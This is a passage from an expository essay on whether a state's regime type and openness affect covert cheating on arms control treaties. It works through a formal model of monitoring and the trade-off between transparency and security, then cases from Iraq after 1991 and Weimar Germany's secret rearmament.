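# Regime type, transparency and cheating on arms control agreements

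## What counts as cheating, and what separates open states from closed ones

In arms control agreements, states bind themselves to limit, ban or give up weapons or military technology. Some agreements cap the number of missiles that two rivals may deploy, and others ban a whole class of weapon, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does with germ weapons. No court or police force can compel a great power to obey an agreement, so every government that signs one has to judge whether the others will comply. Many political scientists think this judgement should depend partly on how the other country governs itself. They argue that democracies make safer partners because journalists, legislators and leakers make a violation hard to keep secret, while a dictatorship can build weapons in secret. If states ever agree on limits to advanced AI, the same argument will come up about compute, the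 specialised chips and running time needed to train and operate AI models.

People use both "cheating" and "democracy" loosely in discussions of arms control. Governments accuse each other of cheating over lawful conduct, and a country can hold fair elections even if its legislature investigates nothing.

### Violations, and things that look like them

Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the research up to that point, borrows the political scientist Oran Young's definition, that a violation occurs when conduct "departs significantly from prescribed behavior". Simmons admits that "significantly" leaves a lot open. Treaties often allow several readings, some governments are slow or ambiguous on purpose, and others try in good faith and fall short. For arms control, it is more useful to define a violation more narrowly, as conduct by a party that breaks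 an agreement still in force for it. A state that never joined the agreement, or has already left it, cannot violate it.

Covert cheating is a deliberate violation that the government tries to hide. The standard example is the Soviet Union, which ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but kept running a huge germ-weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

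In a disputed reinterpretation, a government announces that a treaty permits something its partners thought it forbade. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences, but in 1985 the Reagan administration declared that it allowed the development and testing of space-based defences built on new technologies such as lasers. The Soviet government and a number of American senators rejected this reading. Whether acting on such a reading is a violation depends on who is right about the text, but the government has not hidden anything. Loose drafting makes these disputes more likely. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, points out that treaties mix obligations of different strength ("must" against "should"), and that precise wording leaves a government less room to deny that it has broken a rule.

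Missing a deadline is a more mundane kind of breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States and Russia to destroy their declared stockpiles by April 2012, an already extended deadline. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. These delays were technically breaches, but both governments had declared their stocks, and inspectors watched the destruction. Research on environmental treaties, which Simmons summarises, attributes many such shortfalls to a lack of administrative or technical capacity rather than bad intent.

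A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification is voluntary, as Simmons notes in the later review. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so its 1974 nuclear test did not violate the treaty, although the test alarmed its neighbours.

The last case is open withdrawal, in which a state publicly leaves an agreement under its exit clause. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States left in June 2002. The withdrawal was lawful, and it ended the treaty.

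The argument about secrecy and democracy concerns covert cheating and has little bearing on the other conduct, most of which happens openly. A country could never cheat covertly and still be a poor long-term partner, because each new government abandons the agreements the last one signed. Whether that matters more or less than cheating depends on what the partner fears. A state that worries about a surprise breakthrough will mind a hidden programme far more than six months' notice of withdrawal, whereas one that has dismantled its own weapons because of the deal may find the notice little comfort.

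A clean record also doesn't show that a treaty changed anyone's behavior. Young concedes that the parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1963 agreement that moved nuclear tests underground, had very weak incentives to break it. Simmons treats this as a general problem, since governments tend to sign agreements to do what they were willing to do anyway.

### What "regime type" bundles together

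Regime type means how a state's rulers are chosen and constrained. It includes at least elections, executive constraints (the power of legislatures, courts or ruling-party bodies to block or remove a leader), press freedom, and the rule of law. A single democracy score averages these features together, which hides their different effects when a government secretly breaks a treaty. A newspaper can publish the story, and a legislative committee with subpoena powers can demand the documents. Courts may protect the official who disclosed the violation. An election lets voters remove the leader, but only if they know and care about the violation.

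Two indices supply most of the scores. The older one, Polity, comes from the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organisation. It runs from −10 to +10, with democracy starting at +6. The Center gets the total by subtracting an autocracy score from a democracy score, and builds both from measures of how leaders gain power, what constrains them in office, and how freely political groups compete. Polity has no separate measure of press freedom.

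Polity's measure of executive constraints has seven steps, from unlimited authority at the bottom to "parity or subordination" at the top. One sign of the top step, according to the manual by Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers (2017, *Executive Constraints Concept*), is that a legislature, a ruling party or a council of nobles initiates most important legislation. So a leader can face real constraints without facing voters. This is the main reason to distinguish personalist autocracies from other autocracies. In a personalist autocracy, one leader dominates the party, the army and the security services, and no institution can block the leader's decisions. The leader of a one-party state is more constrained if a senior committee can dismiss him, even if ordinary citizens have no more say than under a personalist autocracy.

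A team at the University of Gothenburg runs the other index, V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), which uses scales from 0 to 1. V-Dem asks country experts, typically five or more for each indicator, to rate things like media censorship or the impartiality of officials. It combines dozens of these indicators into an index with a published margin of uncertainty. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain the two halves of the headline figure. The electoral index covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of association, expression and the media. The liberal component covers checks by the legislature and the courts, the rule of law and civil liberties. Because the electoral index combines media freedom with these other measures, anyone who wants to know whether newspapers in particular deter cheating has to use V-Dem's more specific indicators.

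Countries with similar overall scores can differ widely in their electoral and liberal scores. For 2025, Singapore and Bolivia have almost the same overall score, 0.36 and 0.35. But Singapore ranks 97th in the world on the electoral index (0.43) and 61st on the liberal component (0.77), while Bolivia ranks 71st on the electoral index (0.60) and 110th on the liberal component (0.51). A dominant party can produce a profile like Singapore's by running predictable courts and an orderly civil service while keeping elections tilted in its favor. The opposite profile is harder to explain, since rulers who don't protect civil liberties have no obvious reason to respect election results. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, suggest that elections in such countries mainly serve the elite, whose factions use them to share power in a way each can trust, and they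 consider this arrangement common.

The parts can also change separately and quickly within one country. Between 2024 and 2025, V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the American president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. One indicator measures, on a scale from 0 to 4, whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice. Nord and colleagues report that it dropped from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The scores for elections barely changed, partly because V-Dem rates elections only in election years.

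Polity and V-Dem both record a decline in the United States, but Polity's is much larger. Since 20 January 2025 the Center for Systemic Peace has coded the country as having competitive elections and "Unlimited Executive Authority", the lowest step on its constraints scale, for a total score of 0. "Unlimited" is hard to reconcile with V-Dem's score of 0.84 for the courts, which rests on several independent raters. The Polity coding also comes from a notice on the Center's website, since the dataset it has posted for researchers stops in 2018. Still, on either account the United States kept its competitive elections but lost a good part of its legislative oversight, which is more likely than elections to expose a hidden weapons programme.

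### The reliability claim, link by link

Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, argues that the values and institutions of liberal democracies ought to make their commitments last longer, even though public opinion shifts. He looks to military alliances for evidence. The older view was that democracies make bad partners, and Gaubatz opens with Thucydides, in whose history a group of Athenian oligarchs seize power and tell the Spartan king that he can now make peace with them "instead of the inconstant commons". Gaubatz mostly sides with Machiavelli, who thought republics keep agreements far better than princes do.

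The fullest statement of this view is *Reliable Partners*, in which the political scientist Charles Lipson (2005) argues that constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage" when they deal with each other. Democracies find it hard to bluff or deceive because outsiders can watch their politics. Constitutional rules and independent officials restrain their leaders, who also suffer politically if they abandon public promises. A democracy that is thinking about breaking an agreement debates it openly first, which gives its partner time to take precautions.

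Applied to secret violations of arms control, the domestic part of this comes down to a chain with four links:

1. A violation becomes known at home.
2. Someone there objects to it.
3. The objector can impose a cost on the leader.
4. The leader foresees this and refrains.

*Arms versus Democratic Allies* (DiGiuseppe and Poast, 2016) sets out the version of the argument that relies on voters. The public wants the country to be seen as honouring its commitments. A leader who breaks one looks untrustworthy or incompetent and risks losing office, and fear of that makes leaders keep their commitments. Political scientists call this domestic penalty for publicly breaking a commitment "audience costs".

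The word "publicly" is important here. Nearly all of this literature developed around alliances, trade and the environment. When an ally fails to turn up for a war, everybody notices, and a tariff that nobody knew about would be useless to the politician who imposed it. Writers on those subjects could largely take the first link for granted. With a hidden laboratory, that link is the one most in doubt, and if it fails, the other three do not follow. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai, whose theory Simmons describes, comes closest to addressing this problem. Dai argues that treaty bodies with no power to punish can still matter because voters learn things from their monitoring that they would not otherwise know. Monitoring can inform voters of a violation only if the monitors find evidence of it.

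The second link fails if people at home like the violation. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, gives the example of the steel tariffs of up to 30 percent that the United States imposed in March 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled them illegal, but they were popular in Ohio and Pennsylvania, steel-producing states that the governing party needed to win. Some voters reward a breach, and a frightened public could plausibly do the same over a weapon it expected to keep it safe, as could a town whose factory builds the weapon.

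The third link requires an objector with some power over the leader, and such people exist outside democracies too. DiGiuseppe and Poast observe that the leaders of single-party dictatorships also depend on an audience, though a much smaller one. They put more weight on institutions than on angry voters, since a leader who wants to evade a treaty that the legislature has ratified and made law must also get around legal procedures. The fourth link requires a leader who looks ahead and expects to suffer consequences for cheating. Leaders may not expect this if they think the secret will hold until after the next election, or if they are confident of explaining the breach away by pointing to "new information".

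Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) also challenge the conclusion directly. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, they argue that regular changes of government and the influence of organised interests could make democracies worse at keeping informal promises. On their account, democracies sign formal alliances because they need them more than other states do.

One version of the claim that democracies are more reliable, which Simmons calls democratic legalism, does not depend on fear of exposure. It holds that leaders who are used to obeying courts and constitutions at home bring that habit to international agreements. A democracy that complies out of habit should do so even when it is sure it could cheat in secret, whereas one that complies for fear of exposure should then be about as tempted to cheat as any other state.

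### Open to whom?

Lipson's account combines what foreigners can see with what citizens can punish, though a state can have one without the other. Observability is the chance that outsiders notice a violation in a given period. It depends partly on verification, the agreed and national means of checking that a party keeps an agreement, such as inspectors and satellites. It also depends on the secrecy capacity of the state being checked, which is its government's ability to hide an activity from its own public and from other states.

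An autocracy that lets in inspectors can be easy to observe even though nobody at home would dare complain about what they found. Its partners can still respond if it cheats, and no voters need to be involved. Simmons describes agreements of this kind as self-enforcing, meaning that each side complies as long as it gains more from keeping the deal than from breaking it, and each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. A democracy may limit knowledge of a weapons programme to a few legislators who are legally barred from discussing it. Those legislators might well restrain the president, but a foreign government cannot know whether they did.

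Even an open society may have good reasons to turn inspectors away, because inspections that reveal cheating also reveal military weaknesses. This is called the transparency–security trade-off. Differences in secrecy capacity also distort the historical record, because datasets omit violations that stayed hidden. Treating the known violations as the full set is detection bias. If a democracy breaks a treaty once and a newspaper finds out, while a closed state breaks it three times and nobody finds out, the published count will be one for the democracy and zero for the closed state.

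## How openness changes the payoff from cheating

A government with no scruples about breaking an agreement may still keep it if others would probably find out. The strength of this deterrent depends on the chance of discovery, how much the weapon is worth, and how severe the punishment would be. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, combine these factors in one model to explain why the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016 when rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less. They argue that the transparency–security trade-off often rules out the monitoring a deal would need.

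### The model

Two states, a monitor and a watched state, dispute how to divide something such as territory. The game runs over an endless series of short periods. In each period, the monitor first either offers a split or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. The costly action ends the game. If the monitor makes an offer, the watched state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the split. Rejection also leads to conflict. If the watched state accepts, it can work secretly on a new weapon during that period. The work may well fail, so a programme may have to run for many periods.

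A successful secret effort to arm becomes known at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining, but a failed effort may stay hidden. At the start of the next period, the monitor receives a signal, which represents whatever its spies and satellites have picked up. If the watched state did secret work, the signal reveals it with probability τ (tau) and otherwise looks normal. If the state did no secret work, the signal always looks normal.

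Under a deal, the watched state doesn't arm, and in return the monitor offers it a better split than its current strength could win. If the monitor detects cheating, the deal ends and both sides do what they would have done without one. Depending on the numbers, either conflict follows or the monitor tolerates the arming and offers as little as the watched state will accept.

A deal without inspections can hold if and only if

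δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ (delta) is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, a little under 1;
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon;
- τ is observability, here the chance that the monitor learns of secret work that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from the deal by avoiding arming and conflict, and so the most that the monitor can offer as a reward;
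- k is the cost of one period of secret work;
- W is what the watched state could expect from conflict once it had the weapon;
- V is what it gets if the monitor catches and punishes it.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of getting the weapon times how much better off the state would be with the weapon than being punished, minus the cost of the work. The left-hand side is the reward the state stands to lose times the chance that its cheating comes to light in a given period, either because it succeeds or because it is detected.

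Suppose that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 4, k = 0.1 and W − V = 9. These numbers fit a rivalry in which the collapse of the deal means conflict. Everything in dispute is worth 20 over all time. Conflict would destroy 4 of that, leaving the monitor with 12 and the watched state with 4. A newly armed state could expect 13. The temptation is then 0.755 and the expected loss is 0.38 + 3.42τ, so the deal holds only if τ is at least about 0.11.

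Suppose two states have these same aims and prospects, but τ is 0.3 for one and 0.05 for the other. If the monitor gives the whole surplus as a reward, future compliance is worth 7.6 to each state. One period of cheating is worth about 6.9 to the more visible state, so it complies, and about 7.8 to the less visible state, so it cheats. If each kept working on the weapon until it succeeded or was discovered, the more visible state would get the weapon 27 percent of the time and the less visible state 69 percent.

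The model predicts that the less visible state never gets the chance to cheat, because the monitor can also work out that the state would gain from cheating and so refuses the deal. A violation occurs only if something else goes wrong, such as the monitor overestimating its own intelligence services.

Observability also depends on the weapon. Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties capped battleships without inspections, since a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. Technology can also change how observable a weapon is. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear forces in 1964 but later succeeded in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Soviet political system had hardly opened up in between, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites.

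### Where regime type could enter

The inequality has no term for regime type. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, and so to make deals with each other more easily, but they don't build this into the model. Regime type could plausibly affect four of the quantities in the inequality, though this is an interpretation that goes beyond their model.

Openness most obviously affects τ, outside observability. In an open society, a foreign intelligence service can start with newspapers and budget documents, while in a closed one it may have to recruit spies. A legislative committee that questions officials behind closed doors does not change τ, but it raises k because the officials have to mislead the committee or work around it. In the example, if k rose from 0.1 to about 0.48, the deal would hold even with no outside observability.

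Leaders also differ in how much they want the weapon. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam Hussein thought weapons of mass destruction were the key to defending the country. A ruler who expects to die if he loses power may well put W higher than one who expects to retire. If W rises from 13 to 17, the threshold for τ doubles to 0.22.

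The effect of punishment depends on how much it hurts the people who make the decision. Sanctions that impoverish the public may barely hurt a dictator whose own circle stays rich, so V is higher for him. Raising V from 4 to 6 also moves the threshold to 0.22, because it halves the surplus at stake but reduces the gain from the weapon by less than a quarter.

These effects needn't all favour democracies. Both changes together raise the threshold to 0.44, so even the state with τ = 0.3 would cheat. A democracy that felt threatened and expected friendly states to forgive it could be in that position.

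### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

A closed state could try to solve its credibility problem by admitting inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, some deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and a strong temptation to cheat. But inspectors looking for a banned missile may also learn where the permitted ones are, or which officers are unhappy, and this improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict.

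Inspections therefore involve a transparency–security trade-off. They have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. In the worked example, the watched state can always get about 4.8 by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm, which leaves at most 15.2 of the total of 20 for the monitor. Without inspections, the monitor can expect 12 from conflict. If inspections would raise that payoff above 15.2, the monitor would do better to attack, and the watched state anticipates this and keeps the inspectors out.

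The same inspection can cost a closed state more. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where the press already reports on military affairs and civilian firms own the relevant sites with one where the army owns the sites and the government hides a good deal from its own people. In the second country, inspectors might come across corruption, economic weakness or dissent within the army. So the states that most need inspectors, because outsiders can see so little, also tend to have the most to lose by admitting them. (Democracies have their own reasons to resist, among them company secrets.)

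A state's refusal to open up is weak evidence that it is cheating. In an online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal a state stays closed even when everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a fight.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. The United States later proposed access to only one missile factory, which both governments found acceptable. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

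### Iraq after 1991

Nobody found such a compromise for Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place in the meantime. Iraq obstructed UNSCOM, the new inspectorate responsible for verifying the disarmament, for years. The United States invaded in 2003 and found that the weapons programmes had ended long before.

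In the early years Iraq did have something to hide. The journalist Steve Coll told PBS, in an interview about his book *The Achilles Trap*, that Saddam secretly destroyed his chemical and biological stocks in the summer of 1991, kept no records, and then lied about the history of the programme. In a recorded discussion on 2 May 1995, transcribed in the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with the Revolutionary Council*, a senior adviser reminded Saddam that Iraq had produced biological weapons. Iraq had told the inspectors that 37 tons of imported material were for medical use, but the adviser pointed out that the health ministry needed perhaps 200 kilograms a year. The cover story collapsed that August, when Saddam's son-in-law defected.

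The years from 1996 on are a better test. By then, according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed inspectors, almost entirely at sites such as Saddam's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization. This agency both concealed the programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about his bodyguards. The Special Republican Guard had the same two roles, and attempts to enter its sites led to standoffs in March and June 1996, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. That June, UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns in exchange for access to all facilities, but the obstruction continued.

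Saddam had grounds for his suspicions. The American government was trying to foment a coup against him at the time, although the CIA's review of *The Achilles Trap* describes the effort as poorly resourced. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad in March 1998 as UNSCOM staff and planted listening devices. US officials conceded that the recordings could help track Saddam's guards and pick bombing targets, but called the help modest. In 2002, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the former inspector Scott Ritter alleged that American and British agents had used palace inspections to find out where Saddam lived and took shelter during air raids.

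The pattern of closed sites isn't enough by itself to tell whether Iraq acted out of fear or guilt, since a government hiding weapons might well have closed the same buildings. Senior American officials took it as a sign of guilt. Captured recordings are better evidence of fear, because in them Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American intelligence agencies didn't have these recordings when they concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that those conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption, because analysts didn't expect to find direct evidence against such a skilled concealer.

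Saddam gave a different account after his capture. According to History News Network's *Documents Show Iraqi Dictator's Fears*, he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran than about the United States, and that inspectors "would have directly identified to the Iranians where to inflict maximum damage". Coe and Vaynman reject, for lack of evidence, the common view that he kept the world guessing about his weapons to deter Iran. But his remark to the FBI is about exposing weaknesses, so it describes the same trade-off, with Iran as the enemy instead of the United States.

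Another explanation is that compliance brought no reward. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders were stuck, because further admissions made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial kept sanctions in place. At the May 1995 meeting, one participant complained that whenever Iraq admitted to a problem and fixed it, the chief inspector came back with another. A review of Coll's book in Stars and Stripes (2024) notes that American statements seemed to confirm that sanctions would stay even if Iraq complied. In the model, this amounts to withholding the surplus. A tempted state with no reward to lose will cheat however closely anyone watches it. The lack of reward probably explains some of Iraq's general lack of candour, but fear for Saddam's safety better explains why the worst confrontations were over his palaces and guards.

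### What the model leaves out

The model has no false alarms, so a state that complies is never flagged as cheating. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, although a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. The thresholds can still change a lot. If any alarm permanently ended the deal in the worked example, a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each period would raise the threshold for τ from 0.11 to about 0.16. A 5 percent chance would raise it to about 0.37, and even the more visible state would then cheat. Real governments would usually investigate before abandoning a treaty, but a closed state has fewer ways to show that it has complied. Saddam eventually admitted that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake (Battle 2009, *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*).

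The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out most of the domestic politics in the reliability claim. In the INF talks, Soviet political leaders accepted inspections after concluding that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq's leadership had pervasive trouble controlling its subordinates, so subordinates might not have obeyed an order to cooperate.

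Coe and Vaynman also assume that each government knows the other's payoffs. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that doubt about a rival's motives can make agreement more likely. When a hostile state goes through political upheaval, governments that had expected it to cheat see some chance that it would comply, and they may risk a deal if the monitoring is intrusive enough.

Many treaties have more than one monitor. An international inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied, but both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep other secrets. UNSCOM relied on contributions from 40 or more countries, according to TIME, and any of their experts might have been working for someone else. Monitors can also disagree about punishment. By January 1999, China, France and Russia wanted to replace UNSCOM with a less confrontational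 body. At the May 1995 meeting, an Iraqi official had already proposed asking France, which was signing oil agreements with Iraq, to put pressure on the chief inspector.

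## Press, leaks and whistleblowers as a check on secret violations

For a leak to get a government punished for cheating on a treaty, someone who knows about the secret programme must first realise that it breaks the treaty and decide to talk. A newspaper, a legislator or a foreign embassy must then take up the story. Finally, the government on the other side of the treaty must believe it and care enough to respond. In Coe and Vaynman's model, most of these steps affect τ, the chance that the monitor learns of secret work, while the response determines how severely the cheater is punished. In Weimar Germany, the United States and India, the later steps failed at least as often as the early ones, though people who think open societies can't keep secrets mostly have the early steps in mind.

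### How long a secret lasts

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a simple model of the early steps. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago, but his formula applies to any secret that many people share. In the model, each person has the same small chance p of giving the secret away in any year, by accident or on purpose, and a single leak exposes it. If N people keep the secret for t years, the chance that it gets out is approximately

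L = 1 − exp(−pNt)

Here pNt is the expected number of leaks, and exp(−pNt) is the chance that none occurs. Grimes's own formula uses 1 − (1 − p)^N instead of pN. At his preferred low value of p, this makes little difference until the group reaches tens of thousands of people.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals: PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic science at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for the lowest p that fits. PRISM (30,000 people, 6 years) and Tuskegee (6,700 people, 25 years) both give about 4 leaks per million people per year. The FBI case (500 people, 6 years) gives 245 per million.

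At the lower rate, a secret that 1,000 people share has about a 1 percent chance of getting out within 3 years. With 10,000 people and 5 years, the chance is about 18 percent. At the FBI rate, those chances would be roughly 50 percent and nearly 100 percent.

Five weeks after publication, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in the original formula, which works only if the number of conspirators stays constant. For a shrinking group, it implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time and gives the same answers when numbers are constant, as in the calculations above. It appears again in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

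The estimate of p is much less reliable than the formula. It is based on three secrets that all came out, and Grimes concedes that using only exposed secrets may raise it. If, for every such programme, nine others of the same size stayed secret for just as long, the estimate would fall to a tenth and the 18 percent would become 2 percent. Grimes defends the estimate by saying he chose his other numbers to favour the conspirators, for instance by counting the entire staff of the NSA as knowing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, p would be a hundred times higher. The first error would make the estimate too high and the second too low, and nobody knows the size of either, so we can't tell from the model whether 10,000 people could hide a weapons programme for five years.

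All three secrets are also American. A scientist in a closed Soviet city risked far more by talking than an FBI chemist did, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people for years before defectors described it to the West. Even within one country, some people object more than others to what they know.

It isn't always clear what counts as a leak, either. The Tuskegee doctors published results in medical journals for decades, so the study was hardly secret in the ordinary sense. At the FBI, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about bad forensic work, and they ignored him. In both cases the information had not reached anyone able and willing to act on it.

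Weimar Germany's secret rearmament grew after it became front-page news in 1926, whereas Grimes's model assumes that a conspiracy collapses once it is exposed.

### Weimar Germany's secret in the Soviet Union

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time. General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander from 1920 to 1926, moved much of the forbidden work to the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to inspect.

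Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* describes the German army's secret work in the Soviet Union. In 1921 the army set up a secret office to find German firms willing to build weapons on Soviet soil. The next year it began investing in an aircraft factory outside Moscow and a chemical weapons complex near Samara. The two armies later opened joint bases, including a flying school at Lipetsk and a tank school known as Kama. German chemists travelled to a poison gas laboratory as employees of a "Society for Agricultural Products". The army paid for part of this work from "black funds" that it hid from its own government, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*.

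Rumours reached foreign governments early. In June 1922 a British minister told Parliament that London had received many reports of German arms going to Russia but "no definite proofs" (Hansard 1922). Better evidence came from the aircraft company Junkers, which lost a great deal of money on the Moscow factory. Its owner passed details to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, a far-left polemic of the time, asserts that a Junkers memorandum had been available for nine months when the scandal broke.

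On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian published the story, written by its Berlin correspondent Frederick Voigt. It covered the aircraft factory, plans for poison gas plants, and a munitions ship that had sunk in the Baltic on its way to Germany. A Social Democratic newspaper took it up six days later. *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (McDonough, 2024) reports that dockers in the port of Stettin had seen artillery shells arriving from Russia and admitted receiving extra money to keep quiet.

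On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, told the Reichstag, where he had immunity from prosecution, about the army's secret dealings with Russia. Taranaki Daily News' *Crisis in Reichstag* (1926) reported that he named four ships that had brought shells from Leningrad that autumn. Nationalist members shouted "traitor" and walked out. A Communist speaker, whose party had an interest in protecting Moscow, denied that the army had any dealings with Russia. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to respond to the details, and the next day his government lost a vote of no confidence by 249 to 171.

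Within two weeks, a newspaper had exposed a violation, an opposition politician had taken it up and parliament had removed Marx's government. This appears to fit the reliability argument, but the motion would almost certainly have failed without the hundred or so votes of the nationalists, who had no objection to secret rearmament. McDonough explains that they wanted seats in the next government. They got them in January 1927, and Otto Gessler, the defence minister Scheidemann had wanted to remove, kept his job. The Social Democrats ended up in opposition. *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology of the period, notes that the speech turned moderate parties against them as well as the right, because the moderates also rejected the treaty.

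The Allies did even less. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) notes that they had long known about everything in Scheidemann's speech except the cooperation with the Soviet Union. Days before the Guardian's story, the British foreign secretary had told Parliament that "a certain number of points" on German disarmament were still outstanding (Hansard, 1926). But Britain now saw Germany as a possible partner. On 10 December, a week after the story, the German foreign minister Gustav Stresemann received a share of the Nobel Peace Prize for improving relations with France. In January 1927 the Allies withdrew their inspectors at Britain's request. The inspectors concluded in their final report that Germany had never disarmed and had never intended to.

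The exposure interrupted the work in the Soviet Union. Johnson describes a short "political pause", after which cooperation resumed and expanded with the approval of both Stresemann and Stalin. Lipetsk grew rapidly in 1927, and nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers eventually passed through it. Around the time of the scandal, the army also told the civilian government about its secret programmes, and the two began planning a much larger army together.

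It is hard to establish how much ministers had known before that. War on the Rocks calls the government "largely ignorant" of the work in the Soviet Union, while Koch and colleagues find strong evidence that Stresemann knew and approved of many violations from 1923 onwards. Both could be right if Stresemann knew more than most of his colleagues, or if he knew about the violations at home but little about those abroad. Either way, the army had more civilian support for its evasions after the scandal than before.

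Germany is a hard case for the reliability argument because the Allies had imposed the treaty and most Germans thought it illegitimate, so few voters would punish a government for evading it. A treaty a country had freely negotiated and ratified would probably have more defenders at home. Still, German governments responded to pressure when they expected to suffer for resisting it. When Britain and France jointly threatened in 1920 to occupy German territory, Germany quickly met most of their demands on the size of its army. In 1926 the evidence was more public than ever, but by then the Allies did not want another occupation.

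### The trial of Carl von Ossietzky

Journalists continued to report on the rearmament. On 12 March 1929 the weekly magazine Die Weltbühne published an article on German aviation by the aircraft designer Walter Kreiser, writing under a pseudonym. Its last page and a half indicated that the army was secretly building an air force with the help of the airline Lufthansa and a research institute.

The government risked more leaks if it ignored the article, but prosecuting would confirm to foreign governments that the article was true, with a disarmament conference coming up in Geneva. The foreign ministry resisted a trial for this reason, and the ministries did not agree on one until 1931.

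The court tried Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, behind closed doors that November. Two government witnesses testified that the information was correct and should have stayed secret. The defence wanted to show that other countries had known about the activities for years, but the judges refused to hear any of its 19 witnesses. They ruled that it made no difference whether some people already knew. They also held that a citizen owed loyalty to his country and could not denounce its treaty violations on his own initiative. The court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison.

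Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky entered prison in May 1932 and left under an amnesty that December, but the Nazis arrested him the following February and sent him to a concentration camp. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938. The republic's courts gave some less prominent pacifists longer sentences, of between 10 and 15 years, for revealing illegal stores of weapons. Right-wing paramilitaries murdered others they suspected of doing the same, and the country's highest court held that citizens could act in "self-defence" on behalf of the state.

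Scheidemann had revealed more than Kreiser, but he had parliamentary immunity. Voigt wrote for a newspaper in Manchester, beyond the reach of German judges. The trial did not restore secrecy, and it drew attention abroad to an article that most foreigners had never read. But it showed other Germans what they risked by talking, which in Grimes's terms could lower p for future leaks.

### The American germ-weapons projects

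*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, described three secret projects. The reporters' sources were US officials who disagreed about whether their own government was breaking a treaty.

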